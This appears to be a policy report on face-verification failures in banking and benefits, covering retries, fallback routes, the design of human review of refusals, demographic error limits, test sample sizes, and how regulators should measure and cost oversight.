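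Failures can also persist from one month to the next. Singh and Chhatre (2019), in *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, looked at 3.77 million ration cards that people tried to use in the first half of December 2017. Authentication failed for 94,030 of them, or 2.5%, and 5,264 of those had also failed in November. If November's failure rate was similar and failures in the two months were independent, only about 2,350 cards would have failed in both. The excess is evidence of lasting problems, but some of it may come from invalid numbers or missing records, which caused a small share of the failures. About 94% of the cards that failed in December had no recorded failure in November, so a temporary cause such as a dirty scanner may explain many of them.

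Whether to offer a retry depends on why the scan failed. MicroSave (2024) lists dust, moisture, manual labour and old age among the reasons people need several attempts with a fingerprint, in a guide to Aadhaar's face authentication. People can wipe off dust before trying again, but fingertips worn by manual labour won't recover that quickly. According to an official answer in the Parliament of India, UIDAI promotes face and iris checks to people with worn fingerprints, which is a better response than scanning the same finger again.

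Impostors may gain more from retries than the customers who need them most, because a thief can edit his video between attempts but a customer can't change her face. NIST's authentication guidelines allow five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has adequate protection against presentation attacks, before each further attempt must wait at least 30 seconds. After 50 or 100 failures in a row, the system must switch off the biometric check. If each attack had an independent 7% chance of success, a thief would have about a 50% chance of getting in within ten attempts. NIST presents its limits as upper bounds, and a bank protecting people's savings should stop much sooner. Asking for a different kind of evidence after three failures is a better design than imposing a pause after ten.

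### Putting a price on a refusal

Raising $R$ from £50 to £5,000 shifted the entire band, so whoever sets $R$ largely decides who gets a reviewer. A bank that sets $R$ itself may count the phone call and the risk of losing the customer but leave out the late rent, because the customer pays for that.

Some harms are also hard to express in money. In July 2025 a committee of India's parliament heard that labourers with worn fingerprints and elderly people whose irises no longer matched their records were losing benefits, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. The market price of a missed grain ration captures little of the harm of going hungry, or of being treated as a cheat in front of one's neighbours. The harm may also grow faster than the number of refusals, since a third month without rations is worse than the first.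 And with $A$ at £1,000 and $R$ at £50, the formula treats one theft as equal to 20 people locked out, which many would reject on principle.

Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad one error is compared with the other, even if nobody states it. If a bank has no reviewers and refuses everyone with more than a 5% chance of fraud, it is acting as if a false acceptance were 19 times as bad as a false refusal. Stating the judgement at least lets others dispute it. That is a good reason to publish $R$, but it doesn't show that anyone can put the right value on hunger or humiliation.

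A regulator who doubts that such a value exists can instead cap wrongful refusals. It could require, for example, that no more than one genuine attempt in 1,000 leaves the customer locked out after 24 hours, which should be enough time for retries, fallback routes and reviews. In the bank's month, that would allow 999 people to be locked out. The software's first decisions leave 9,990 locked out and three attempts leave about 1,250, but reviewing every refusal leaves about 600. The bank would therefore have to provide reviewers or a good fallback route, whatever it thought a refusal cost. It could still use the formula to find the cheapest way of staying under the cap.

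A cap on the final outcome fits the harm better than NIST's limit on the FNMR, which applies to single comparisons. An operator can meet that limit even if the same people fail every time, or exceed it even if everyone gets in on the second try. NIST also sets a stricter limit for proofing than the 5% it recommends for authentication, even though a failed login can shut someone out of money they already have.

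An operator can most easily meet a cap on refusals by accepting nearly everyone, so the cap needs a matching limit on false acceptances or a rule that makes the operator pay for fraud. When the harm from each type of error is unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* similarly sets separate limits on how many cases from each class the software may leave undecided. A regulator could likewise limit how many genuine customers have to wait for a reviewer.

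An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the check hardly works. Temoshok and colleagues allow a demographic group's error rate to be at most 25% higher than the overall rate, so an overall FNMR of 1% would allow 1.25% for any group. The same margin could apply to the cap on final refusals. But demographic categories will miss some people the system keeps turning away, because worn fingertips and bad reference photographs occur in every group. The cap should therefore count people as well as attempts, with a much lower limit on how many can be locked out two months in a row. In Andhra Pradesh, counting repeated lockouts would have identified the 5,264 ration cards that could not be seen from the 2.5% failure rate.

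## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Identifying customers whom the software keeps refusing helps them only if the reviewer can learn something new about the case and act on it. In the case of the bank customer who lost her phone, the app has now refused her third selfie, so under the model wording a person must examine her case.

### From the third refusal to the answer

The third refusal should open the case automatically, and the deadline should run from then so that time in the queue counts. The app should tell the customer at once that a person will decide, by when, and what she can send in the meantime, such as a photograph of her passport. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), requires organisations, when they deliver a decision, to explain how to challenge it. They must also explain the individual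 decision, so a link to the privacy notice isn't enough.

The reviewer should first see the pictures and their dates, without the software's score. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) cites research in which people matched unfamiliar faces more accurately when they saw several images of the same person at once. The bank should therefore show all three selfies and any earlier pictures it has lawfully kept. The reviewer rates how likely the faces are to match and can answer "not sure". The screen shows the score, the image quality and any attack warning only after the reviewer saves that rating.

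The reviewer can check the account history, ask for documents, or call the customer on a number she registered well before the attempt. The ICO says reviewers should have all the data the system used and should consider anything the person adds. If the reference photograph is nine years old, a recent passport may settle the question quickly.

The bank should set out in advance what each outcome requires. The reviewer should have at least one piece of evidence besides the face comparison to let the customer in, and a reason besides the low score to refuse her, such as a document that doesn't match the account. If they have neither, they should send her to a stronger check.

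The bank can model its case records on NIST's rules for trusted referees. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to record why a referee took part, who it was, what evidence the applicant presented, what the referee decided and the reason for any refusal. The ICO's audit toolkit page *Human review* recommends logging every override with its reasons, as well as the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. If the bank asked for reasons only when reviewers overrode the software, agreeing would be quicker than overriding. Requiring one sentence of reasons in every case avoids this imbalance. The law firm DLA Piper describes the imbalance in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) and warns that it can turn a support tool into the real decision-maker.

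Finally, the bank tells the customer what the reviewer decided, why, and how she can contest it. The app should show only the outcome, and the bank should send the reasons to contact details registered before the attempt, because the person using the app may be an impostor.

### The reviewer's skill and authority

Section 3.12 of NIST's proofing guidelines, by Temoshok and colleagues, requires providers to train staff who compare faces to identify facial characteristics, unique traits and other signs of a match or non-match. Providers must assess these staff, reassess them every year and retrain anyone who needs it. The training must reflect realistic attacks, for example by having staff compare applicants with images of relatives, twins and lookalikes. For live video sessions, staff must have resources that support accurate comparison, such as high-quality video, high-definition monitors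 and image analysis software. Providers must document the training and assessments, and share the records on request with organisations that rely on their checks.

The same requirements apply when staff manually review a failed automated comparison. Section 3.12 gives the example of a search for duplicate enrolments, but the requirements also cover a provider that chooses to review failed selfies during proofing.

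The assessment in section 3.12 of NIST's proofing volume has no pass mark, which is its main weakness. A provider could find that its staff accept a quarter of lookalikes, retrain them and let them continue reviewing. Years of service and short courses did little to improve face matching among the Sydney passport officers, so a bank that adopts the section should add a minimum score and give other work to people who fall below it. The bank should also apply the section to account recovery, which the NIST volume doesn't cover.

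The ICO is more concerned with the reviewer's role in the decision. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful human involvement requires a person who should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
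- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria in every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. A review counts as involvement if it happens before the bank applies the decision. A later review at the customer's request is "human intervention", a safeguard for a decision that was still solely automated. These criteria could change, since the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in its report *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026).

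Under the ICO's audit toolkit, reviewers should have manageable caseloads, independence and enough standing to influence senior managers, and their job descriptions should show the reporting lines. The organisation should also be able to reopen decisions if it finds that a reviewer has been acting wrongly. The toolkit gives no figure for a manageable caseload, so the operator has to calculate one.

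### Choices in the procedure

Judging the faces before seeing the software's result protects the reviewer from the deference found in experiments. The result is also useful evidence, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends showing outputs with confidence scores. Saving a first rating before revealing the score provides that protection and still lets the reviewer use the score. But someone who reviews only refusals already knows what the software decided, so mixing some accepted attempts into the queue would help.

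The EDPS also recommends that *more than one person* independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects, and that organisations document how they break ties. The effect of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table assumes that reviewers err independently, at the Sydney officers' rates.

| Who decides | Impostors accepted | Genuine customers refused |
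|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14% | 6% |
| Two, and both must accept | 2% | 12% |
| Two, and either may accept | 26% | 0.4% |
| Two, with a third to break ties | 5% | 1% |

Having two people review each case, with a third to decide when they disagree, makes the review less likely to accept an impostor or reject a genuine user. It takes a little over twice as much reviewer time per case as a single review. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller than if their errors were independent. The extra time is justified when a decision could release someone's savings or cut off a benefit, but not for every selfie that is too dark.

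Reviewing images alone costs less than live contact and suits cases in which the software struggled with poor light or an old photograph. Temoshok and colleagues require attack detection at the time of capture if staff compare proofing images later. In a live session, the agent must give random cues, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face, which may expose a forged video. A live call is worth the extra time after an attack warning or when a scammer may be coaching the customer, although ID.me's agents missed many deepfakes on such calls.

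In-house staff usually know the account systems and can restore access themselves. Contractors can cover nights and busy periods, but more people then see customers' faces, and paying per case encourages reviewers to rush. The ICO tells organisations to check that outsourced reviews happen at the right stage and as instructed. The contract should also let reviewers change the result directly. If they can only send a recommendation to a bank employee who approves it unread, no one with authority over the result has examined the case.

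Suspending an account before a person reviews the case carries legal as well as practical risk. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, these included temporary deactivations on suspicion of fraud. Uber told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that such suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. Uber has appealed, and the case concerned fraud flags and customer ratings rather than face checks. Still, a platform would be unwise to assume that later human review makes an automated suspension lawful.

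A courier platform could let the courier keep working while someone reviews the failed selfie. An impostor might then make deliveries for up to an hour. The platform has to weigh that risk against the pay an honest courier would lose if blocked. The bank has an easier choice because it can block only the risky changes, as the model wording allows.

### When another route is better

Having a person compare two images helps most when the problem is visible in them, and the remedy is then often a new picture. It helps less against impostors who get past a strict system. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four commercial algorithms. The researchers selected high-scoring pairs of strangers at three security levels from nearly nine million comparisons of passport-style photographs. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine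 of these false matches and three genuine pairs without seeing the software's decision. The volunteers caught some false matches, but fewer at stricter thresholds. So if a bank raises its threshold to keep impostors out, its reviewers will probably be worse at spotting those who still get through.

Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others, and Edakoth and colleagues suggest considering this when choosing software. But each algorithm supplied only nine false matches, so a few unusually hard pairs could explain much of the difference.

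For many failed checks, a fallback route gives better evidence than another comparison.

| Why the face check failed | Better evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Old reference image | Passport chip, then a new comparison | Needs the passport and a phone that can read it |
| Possible twin or lookalike | A security key or other factor registered earlier | A relative may have access to it |
| Attack warning | A visit in person | Travel and waiting time |
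| Wrong picture on file | Documents and a visit in person | Staff must also correct the record |

The chip in a modern passport contains the holder's portrait and a digital signature from the issuing country. Software can verify the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the data. This gives a bank a trustworthy portrait to compare with a new selfie, though the portrait may be several years old. The signature doesn't show who is holding the passport, so the bank still needs the face comparison or another check of the person.

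Some fallback routes need no picture. At the lowest of NIST's three assurance levels, Temoshok and colleagues let applicants return a code sent to a confirmed address or report the amount of a small payment made to a confirmed bank account. For people without the usual documents, they recommend that, if the risk allows, someone who knows the applicant be able to vouch for them. The provider must first prove that person's identity to at least the same level.

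### How many reviewers

The bank from the previous calculation refuses 10,990 attempts a month, or about 366 a day. The two minutes per case in that calculation covered only looking at the pictures. With documents and a phone call, a review might take 12 minutes, so a reviewer with six hours a day for casework could finish 30 cases. The bank would need at least 13 reviewers on duty each day, and 15 would leave some slack. Keeping 15 on duty seven days a week takes 21 employees working five days each, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

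Now suppose that a faulty app update darkens everyone's selfies and triples refusals to 1,098 a day for five days. If $\lambda$ cases arrive each day for $S$ days and each of $n$ reviewers finishes $\mu$ a day, the backlog at the end is $S(\lambda - n\mu)$. To decide the last of those cases within $D$ days, the reviewers must be able to clear that backlog in $D$ days, which means

$$n \geq \frac{\lambda S}{\mu(S + D)}$$

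With a one-day deadline, the bank needs 31 reviewers on duty. If it can't find them, it has to give up either the deadline or the procedure.

| What the bank does | Reviewers on duty | Minutes per case | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its staff and procedure | 15 | 12 | 7 days |
| Keeps its staff and deadline | 15 | 6 | 1 day |
| Keeps its procedure and deadline | 31 | 12 | 1 day |

In the first row, the backlog takes another 39 days to clear after the fault ends. In the second, rubber-stamping starts when reviewers skip the phone call to save six minutes, and a report that counts only deadlines doesn't reveal this. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, which prevents rubber-stamping by letting the queue grow where managers can see it.

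A short deadline also makes daily averages misleading. Suppose a courier platform has 200 failed checks a day, each needing six minutes of review, and 120 of them arrive between five and seven in the evening. One reviewer on duty around the clock could handle them within a 24-hour deadline, but a one-hour deadline would require at least four reviewers during the evening peak.

Few companies will pay for 16 extra reviewers just in case there is a bad week, so the bank needs a plan for reducing the number of cases. The ICO's toolkit suggests being able to switch to a manual or hybrid process if the system fails. This bank has far too many selfies to check by hand, though that might work for a small operator. It would do better to withdraw the update, send customers to other routes, and give its reviewers the cases in which a delay would do most harm. The EDPS says that a system needing frequent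 human intervention to work properly should not be in use until the organisation has fixed it.

### Protecting the images and the reviewers

For the first rating, the reviewer needs only the faces and their dates, so the customer's balance and address can stay hidden. The EDPS recommends masking any sensitive data that the review does not strictly require. The bank should also log who opens each image, block downloads, and delete extra copies once the deadline for challenging the decision has passed. Temoshok and colleagues require a provider that records a proofing video to notify the applicant and obtain consent first, and to publish how long it keeps recordings.

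If the software rejects an impostor, they may try to persuade the reviewer instead, perhaps by posing as a distressed customer whose rent is due today. NIST requires agents to be trained in the signs of manipulation and coercion and to have a way to flag suspected fraud. That method must be covert when the applicant is in the room.

The bank can design its procedure to make reviewers harder to persuade. Reviewers should call the registered number rather than rely on an incoming call, and they should distrust a recently changed number. All attempts on one account should stay in one case, so that a refused caller can't start again with a more lenient reviewer. No single reviewer should be able to waive the required evidence, however urgent the caller's story. Reviewers still decide the result, and an honest customer in a hurry can use a different fallback route.

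### Signs of a token review

The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An operator can check its records to see whether its reviewers are really making the decisions.

Near-total agreement with the software is a common warning sign, but its meaning depends on how many errors there are to find. In the bank's month, 9,990 of the 10,990 refusals are wrong, so good reviewers should overturn about nine in ten. If they uphold 95%, the review has failed, unless far more impostors are trying to get in than the bank thinks. Near-total agreement on acceptances could be correct, because the software lets in so few impostors. DLA Piper also notes that very few overrides can mean either an excellent system or too much trust in it.

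Decisions made in seconds are easy to find in the logs. The EDPS recommends measuring reviewers' average reaction time, but an average can hide a reviewer who spends half an hour on one case and five seconds on each of the next 20. The share of cases that reviewers close without opening the customer's documents is more revealing. Some quick decisions are reasonable, such as asking for a new picture when the selfie is completely black.

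Reviewers may have no power in practice to overrule the software, even if their job description says they do. A reviewer will learn to agree with the software if only disagreement requires a manager's signature, or if their targets count only closed cases. The EDPS recommends making override controls easy to reach and letting operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

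An automated refusal message is the sign customers are most likely to notice when a review can't change the outcome. A customer sends a copy of her passport and gets the same message as before, with no mention of the passport and no way to reply. A template is harmless if a reviewer chose it after reading what she sent. But if the log shows that the message went out before anyone opened the copy of her passport, no one reviewed her case.

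## The evidence a regulator should ask for

A log can show that nobody opened one customer's passport, but a regulator has to judge thousands of cases, mostly from figures that operators supply. The amount of evidence it needs depends on the decision. A few well-documented cases can be enough to put a use in the high-risk class if they show serious harm that nobody corrected in time. Taking a use out of the class requires far more data, because an absence of known victims may only mean that nobody looked for them. To prove that review works, an operator has to show that people end up better off with it than they would under the best automated process the operator could have run.

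| Evidence | What it is good for | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Comparing algorithms on the same images | Bad cameras, confusing apps, people who give up |
| Operational test | Measuring the whole process on real devices | Impostors nobody detects |
| Complaints | Finding harms that nobody expected | People who don't complain |
| Follow-up of people who gave up | Measuring lasting harm | People who don't reply |

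Laboratory and live performance can differ greatly. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products with 3,991 people in the United States, who photographed their identity documents and took selfies on their own phones. The best product wrongly refused 10.5% of them and the worst refused 53.1%. These figures count every cause of refusal, including unreadable documents and false attack warnings, so they are not comparable with an FNMR. But three of the five products used face algorithms that NIST had tested, and a good laboratory result for the algorithm is a poor guide to how many people the whole product will turn away.

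ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric testing, distinguishes technology evaluations, which use stored images, from scenario evaluations, which are end-to-end trials with volunteers. A regulator should ask for both, and then for results from the live service.

Complaints can prompt an investigation that no test would have. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* traces a fine for automatic account deactivations, evidently the Dutch case against Uber, to complaints from 171 people. British businesses have had to run a data protection complaints process since 19 June 2026 (ICO, 2026), so a regulator could ask them to count complaints about failed biometric checks separately. But the count depends on how easy it is to complain and whether anyone responds, so a low number is not evidence that a use is safe. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of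 action on complaints* (2026) reports accusations that the ICO itself ignored thousands of complaints.

### NIST's 25% rule

Temoshok and colleagues allow any demographic group's error rates to exceed the whole population's by at most 25%. If the overall FNMR is 0.006, or six wrongful refusals in 1,000 genuine comparisons, no group's rate may exceed 0.0075. If the overall FMR is 0.0001, no group's rate may exceed 0.000125. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. They must also use one fixed threshold for everyone, so they cannot bring a failing group within the margin by giving it an easier threshold.

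Comparing a group with the whole population understates differences for large groups, because they pull the average towards their own rate. Suppose a group makes up half the population and has an FNMR of 0.0075, while the overall rate is 0.006. The other half's rate is then 0.0045, so the system refuses the first group 67% more often than the second and still passes. A group that makes up 80% of the population can never fail the test. The rule is strictest for small groups, which are also the hardest to collect data on. Comparing each group with everyone outside it would remove this effect.

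A limit on the ratio can also favour a bad algorithm. In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed results that Wu and Bowyer published in 2023 for five face recognition algorithms. On Asian faces, one algorithm failed to match 35% of genuine pairs for women and 20% for men. Another failed to match 10% for women and 3.2% for men. The first has the smaller ratio between women's and men's failure rates, 1.7 against 3.1, although it rejects three and a half times as many genuine pairs for women. NIST's separate limit on the overall FNMR rules out such an algorithm, so a regulator that adopts the 25% rule should adopt that limit too.

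Temoshok and colleagues require all these tests to conform to ISO/IEC 19795-1 and to 19795-10, which covers differences between demographic groups. Independent bodies must test the algorithms periodically. The provider must also assess performance in conditions close to live use, using volunteers if real users take part, and publish at least a summary of the results. But section 3.11 itself sets no minimum number of participants, and a small test is unlikely to detect a breach of the 25% rule.

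### How many attempts a test needs

If 1,000 people from each of two groups take a test, and the true rates are 0.006 and 0.0075, the tester should expect six wrongful refusals in one group and seven or eight in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap that small. The number of attempts needed from each group to distinguish rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

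The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With NIST's two rates, $n$ is about 47,000, which would produce about 282 refusals in one group and 353 in the other. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use a slightly different formula that gives almost the same answer. Each group's attempts should come from 47,000 different people, because someone with an old reference photograph may fail every time.

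More accurate algorithms require larger tests. If the overall FNMR fell to 0.1%, checking the same 25% margin would take about 280,000 attempts per group. Checking it for NIST's false match example would take about 2.8 million comparisons per group. At rates this low, a regulator could reasonably give more weight to the number of extra people refused than to the ratio, which Ivrissimtzis and colleagues show becomes unstable as errors approach zero.

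A rule that passes every operator unless a test finds a statistically significant difference rewards small tests, because they are less likely to detect one. The operator should instead have to show that the largest difference consistent with its data is acceptable, which would give it a reason to collect more data.

The FMR limit needs a similar calculation. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent comparisons is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

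$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a system's false match rate (FMR) is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons between different people with no false matches. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system whose true FMR is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test about 5% of the time, while one with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 would pass about 74% of the time.

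A supplier can make about 30,000 pairs from only 246 people, but those pairs are not independent. Each person appears in 245 of them, so one unusual face can change the result. Making 30,000 pairs with no one in common would take 60,000 people. Testers can reuse people if they allow for the overlap in their calculations, but they will then need more than 30,000 comparisons.

### Small operators and pooled tests

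A credit union with 2,000 account recovery attempts a month, a tenth of them from customers over 75, would need almost 20 years to collect 47,000 attempts from that age group. The credit union would have replaced its algorithm many times by then. Requiring such evidence from every operator would leave only the largest in the market or, more likely, produce many meaningless reports.

An independent laboratory could test each version of an algorithm once, on behalf of every operator that uses it. Operators could also pool their live results, provided they use the same version, threshold and capture software. Otherwise the pool may combine results from good and bad products. The regulator should choose the laboratory or the test images, because a supplier that pays for its own test has an interest in making it easy.

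Pooled results can hide a fault at one operator, such as an app that darkens selfies or a branch that enrolled customers in poor lighting. Each operator still needs a local check, but it can be much smaller if it only has to catch serious faults. Fewer than 300 attempts from each group are enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 5%, with the same power and significance level as before.

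### Differences between groups today

Error rates still differ between demographic groups, but the differences vary so much between products that a general figure would be of little use. NIST's evaluation reports results for individual algorithms by age, sex and country of origin. The failures on people enrolled as young teenagers show that age can have a large effect even on a recent algorithm's accuracy. The Home Office's figures for the British police database came from one-to-many searches, so they do not apply directly to a selfie check.

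In a study of remote identity checks, Fatima and colleagues found that one product refused 15.8% of all participants but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin tones. Another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than average. For the other three products, every group's refusal rate was within the study's margins of error. One of these three refused 53.1% of all participants, so equal treatment alone does not make a product acceptable.

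Regulators should copy how the study compared groups. Fatima and colleagues resampled their participants 1,000 times to find one margin wide enough for all 13 groups. Separate tests at the 5% level, if independent, would have raised at least one false alarm about half the time. But with fewer than 4,000 people, the margin for the best product was 4.5 percentage points either way. A group's refusal rate could have been 43% above average and still within that margin, so passing this test did not show that a product met a 25% limit. The data also date from August 2023 to April 2024, and suppliers may have changed the products since.

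In the figures that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues reanalysed, one algorithm failed to match Asian women about three times as often as Asian men, but failed to match Indian men nearly twice as often as Indian women. An average for all women or all Asian people can conceal such differences. A regulator should ask for results for each combination of sex and ethnicity, though each one needs its own large sample. It should also insist on results for the exact algorithm version and threshold in use.

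### Measuring the review

The reversal rate is the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. A low rate is ambiguous, though regulators may be tempted to rely on it because it is easy to calculate. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes official advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the machine's recommendation, and counting how often they agree with it seems a natural way to check. Two invented sets of 1,000 refusals illustrate the ambiguity.

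| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Poor software, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine customers refused by the software | 80 | 910 |
| Impostors refused by the software | 920 | 90 |
| How reviewers decide | They get 2% of each group wrong | They reverse one case in ten without looking |
| Reversal rate | About 10% | 10% |
| Genuine customers still refused | About 2 | 819 |

A high rate is ambiguous too, since reviewers who let everyone in would reverse every refusal.

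Inserting test cases with known answers into the queue would distinguish the two processes. The careful reviewers would admit 98% of genuine test customers, and the careless ones 10%. The cases need convincing documents and account histories, and should include relatives, lookalikes and forged videos. The people pictured must have agreed to the use of their images, and a wrong answer must not open a real account. The bank should also keep impostors about as rare in the queue as usual, or the test will overstate its reviewers' accuracy.

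One test case per working day gives each reviewer about 220 a year. If half are impostors and a reviewer accepts 14% of them, the reviewer's true rate could be from about 8% to 20%. That is precise enough to identify a very weak reviewer but not to rank the rest. A regulator should therefore ask for results for the whole team, which are more reliable. It could also submit its own test cases. Fatima and colleagues submitted known frauds at random so that suppliers could not do well by approving everyone, and the same precaution would work with a bank.

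Every rate also needs a stated denominator. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece on police searches, cites Western Australia, where more than 905,000 face scans produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The wrong alerts were 0.0009% of scans but nearly 4% of alerts. Similarly, a bank might reverse half of the refusals that customers challenge. If only 100 of 10,000 refused customers challenged theirs, that rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,900 were wrongly refused.

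Figures on how long decisions take must include open cases, because a bank that reports only closed cases can improve its average by leaving the hardest ones unfinished. The regulator should ask for the share of cases decided by the deadline and the waiting time for the slowest 5%.

The evidence should show, for each group, how many customers had access 24 hours after their first failed attempt, whether through a retry, a reviewer or a fallback route. Reviewers might treat everyone alike but take much longer to reach customers who need an interpreter. Banks usually know their customers' ages but not their skin tones, and collecting skin tone data from everyone would intrude on their privacy. Banks can instead ask a sample of volunteers to pick their own shade from a chart, as Fatima and colleagues did.

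### People who leave no record

The ICO's *How do we demonstrate our compliance with our data protection obligations?* tells operators to monitor their rates of false acceptance and rejection. This is hard because a bank's logs don't show which decisions were wrong, and a genuine customer who gives up looks the same in them as an impostor who gives up.

A system can look more accurate than it is when its error rates leave out people who gave up. Fatima and colleagues excluded people who quit before trying all five products, and they warn that this may have understated the error rates. In a live service, the bank should randomly sample people whose last attempt failed or who closed the app halfway, and reach them through contact details they registered earlier. It should ask whether they got in another way and how the delay affected them.

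Some customers won't reply when the bank contacts them, and the report should show how much the missing replies could change the result. If the bank contacts 100 people, 40 answer and 10 of those are still locked out, the share of the 100 still locked out could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The estimate is 25% if the 60 who didn't answer resemble the 40 who did, but people who have lost their phones are more likely to be locked out and less likely to answer. Trying harder to reach a small sample is usually better than sending one message to a large one.

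Random audits of refusals are also informative. If a bank thoroughly investigated 400 randomly chosen refusals, it could estimate the share that were impostors to within about three percentage points. In the example bank's month, that share was about 9%.

Auditing acceptances is much less productive because impostors are rare among them. If 70 of the bank's 989,000 monthly acceptances were successful attacks, the bank would need to investigate about 42,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding one. A better design samples suspicious acceptances more heavily. The bank might investigate one in ten of those followed by a large payment to a new payee, and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each impostor found in the suspicious group then represents about ten impostors, and each one found elsewhere represents about 1,000.

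The bank still needs to include ordinary cases in the sample, or it will find fraud only where it already expects it. But finding no fraud in those cases is weak reassurance. If the bank audits one in every 1,000 ordinary acceptances and finds no impostors, there could still be as many as 3,000 undetected, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The rest of the evidence has to come from victims' reports and from account holders' replies to messages asking them to confirm an authentication attempt.

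### How the ICO costed its guidance

A regulator should also show what its own rules will cost and achieve. The ICO estimates in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), that reading its new guidance will cost each organisation £111. This assumes that a manager costing £35 an hour reads 14,184 words at 75 words a minute. The ICO also estimates that 44,000 UK businesses make solely automated decisions. Multiplying the two estimates gives a total of about £4.9 million.

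The ICO admits that £111 is a lower bound, since several teams in a large company will read the guidance. The 44,000 is also uncertain because it comes from a survey figure of 1%. If that figure is rounded to the nearest whole percent, the true count could be from about 22,000 to 66,000.

The estimated benefits have a more serious problem. The ICO's table lists a saving of £4.7 million a year in legal fees, but according to a footnote, this comes from the 2025 Act, not the guidance. Without that saving, the ICO has a monetary estimate for a cost but for none of the benefits. It concludes that the guidance will probably do more good than harm. That may well be right, since preventing a few wrongly frozen accounts could justify spending £111 on reading the guidance, but it is a judgement that the figures don't establish.

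The evidence on human oversight comes from what companies say about themselves. In a government survey of businesses using AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO reasons that solely automated decisions are uncommon partly because many systems keep some human involvement, but its recruitment report found that employers often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Inserting test cases would be a far better way to check human involvement than another survey.

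The assessment covers all automated decisions and contains no data on biometric errors or reviewers' accuracy. The ICO attributes most compliance costs to the legislation, so it doesn't estimate the cost of reviewers' time. An assessment of a rule requiring human review would need to include that cost. At 12 minutes each and the ICO's £35 an hour, the example bank's 10,990 monthly reviews would cost about £77,000, nearly 700 times the reading cost. If reviewers let about 9,400 genuine customers back in, the cost is roughly £8 per customer, before counting any losses to impostors. A regulator could then ask whether a fallback route would let the same customers back in for less.

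### Tightening and relaxing the rule

The ICO says it will design its monitoring once the guidance is final, and gives no date for a review. A rule on human review should state in advance which results will change it. Otherwise, people will argue after each disappointing result about whether it is bad enough to justify a change. The numbers in this table are proposals, and a regulator should adjust them to the harm at stake.

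| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrongful lockouts after 24 hours are clearly above 1 in 1,000 genuine attempts | Widen the review band or add a fallback route within a month |
| A group's error rate is clearly more than 25% above everyone else's | Correct or replace the software, and review all its refusals until then |
| Reviewers accept more than 5% of inserted impostors | Require further evidence of identity before any reversal |
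| More than 5% of cases miss the deadline two months running | Add reviewers or reduce the number of automatic refusals |
| The operator changes the algorithm or threshold, or a new kind of attack appears | Test again before relying on earlier results |
| Lockouts and fraud both stay clearly below their limits for a year | Allow the use to leave the high-risk class |

"Clearly" should mean that the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of the limit. For example, an operator could show that a use should leave the class by following 3,000 randomly chosen genuine attempts to the end and finding nobody still locked out after 24 hours. By the rule of three, that result supports a lockout rate below 1 in 1,000. If an individual is seriously harmed, the regulator should still be able to tighten the rule without waiting for a large sample.

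An operator that wants to drop its reviewers must count as locked out everyone the reviewers let in after the system wrongly rejected them. Otherwise, it could use the low number of lockouts that the reviewers achieved to justify removing them. About 1,250 of the example bank's customers still fail after three attempts, and the limit is 999. The bank could meet that part of the test with a fallback route that lets about a fifth of those customers back in within a day.

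If test cases inserted into the review queue show that reviewers are less accurate than the software, the regulator should let the operator stop using reviewers to compare faces. The operator should still have to give people who fail the automated check a better way to prove their identity, such as a passport chip or a visit in person.

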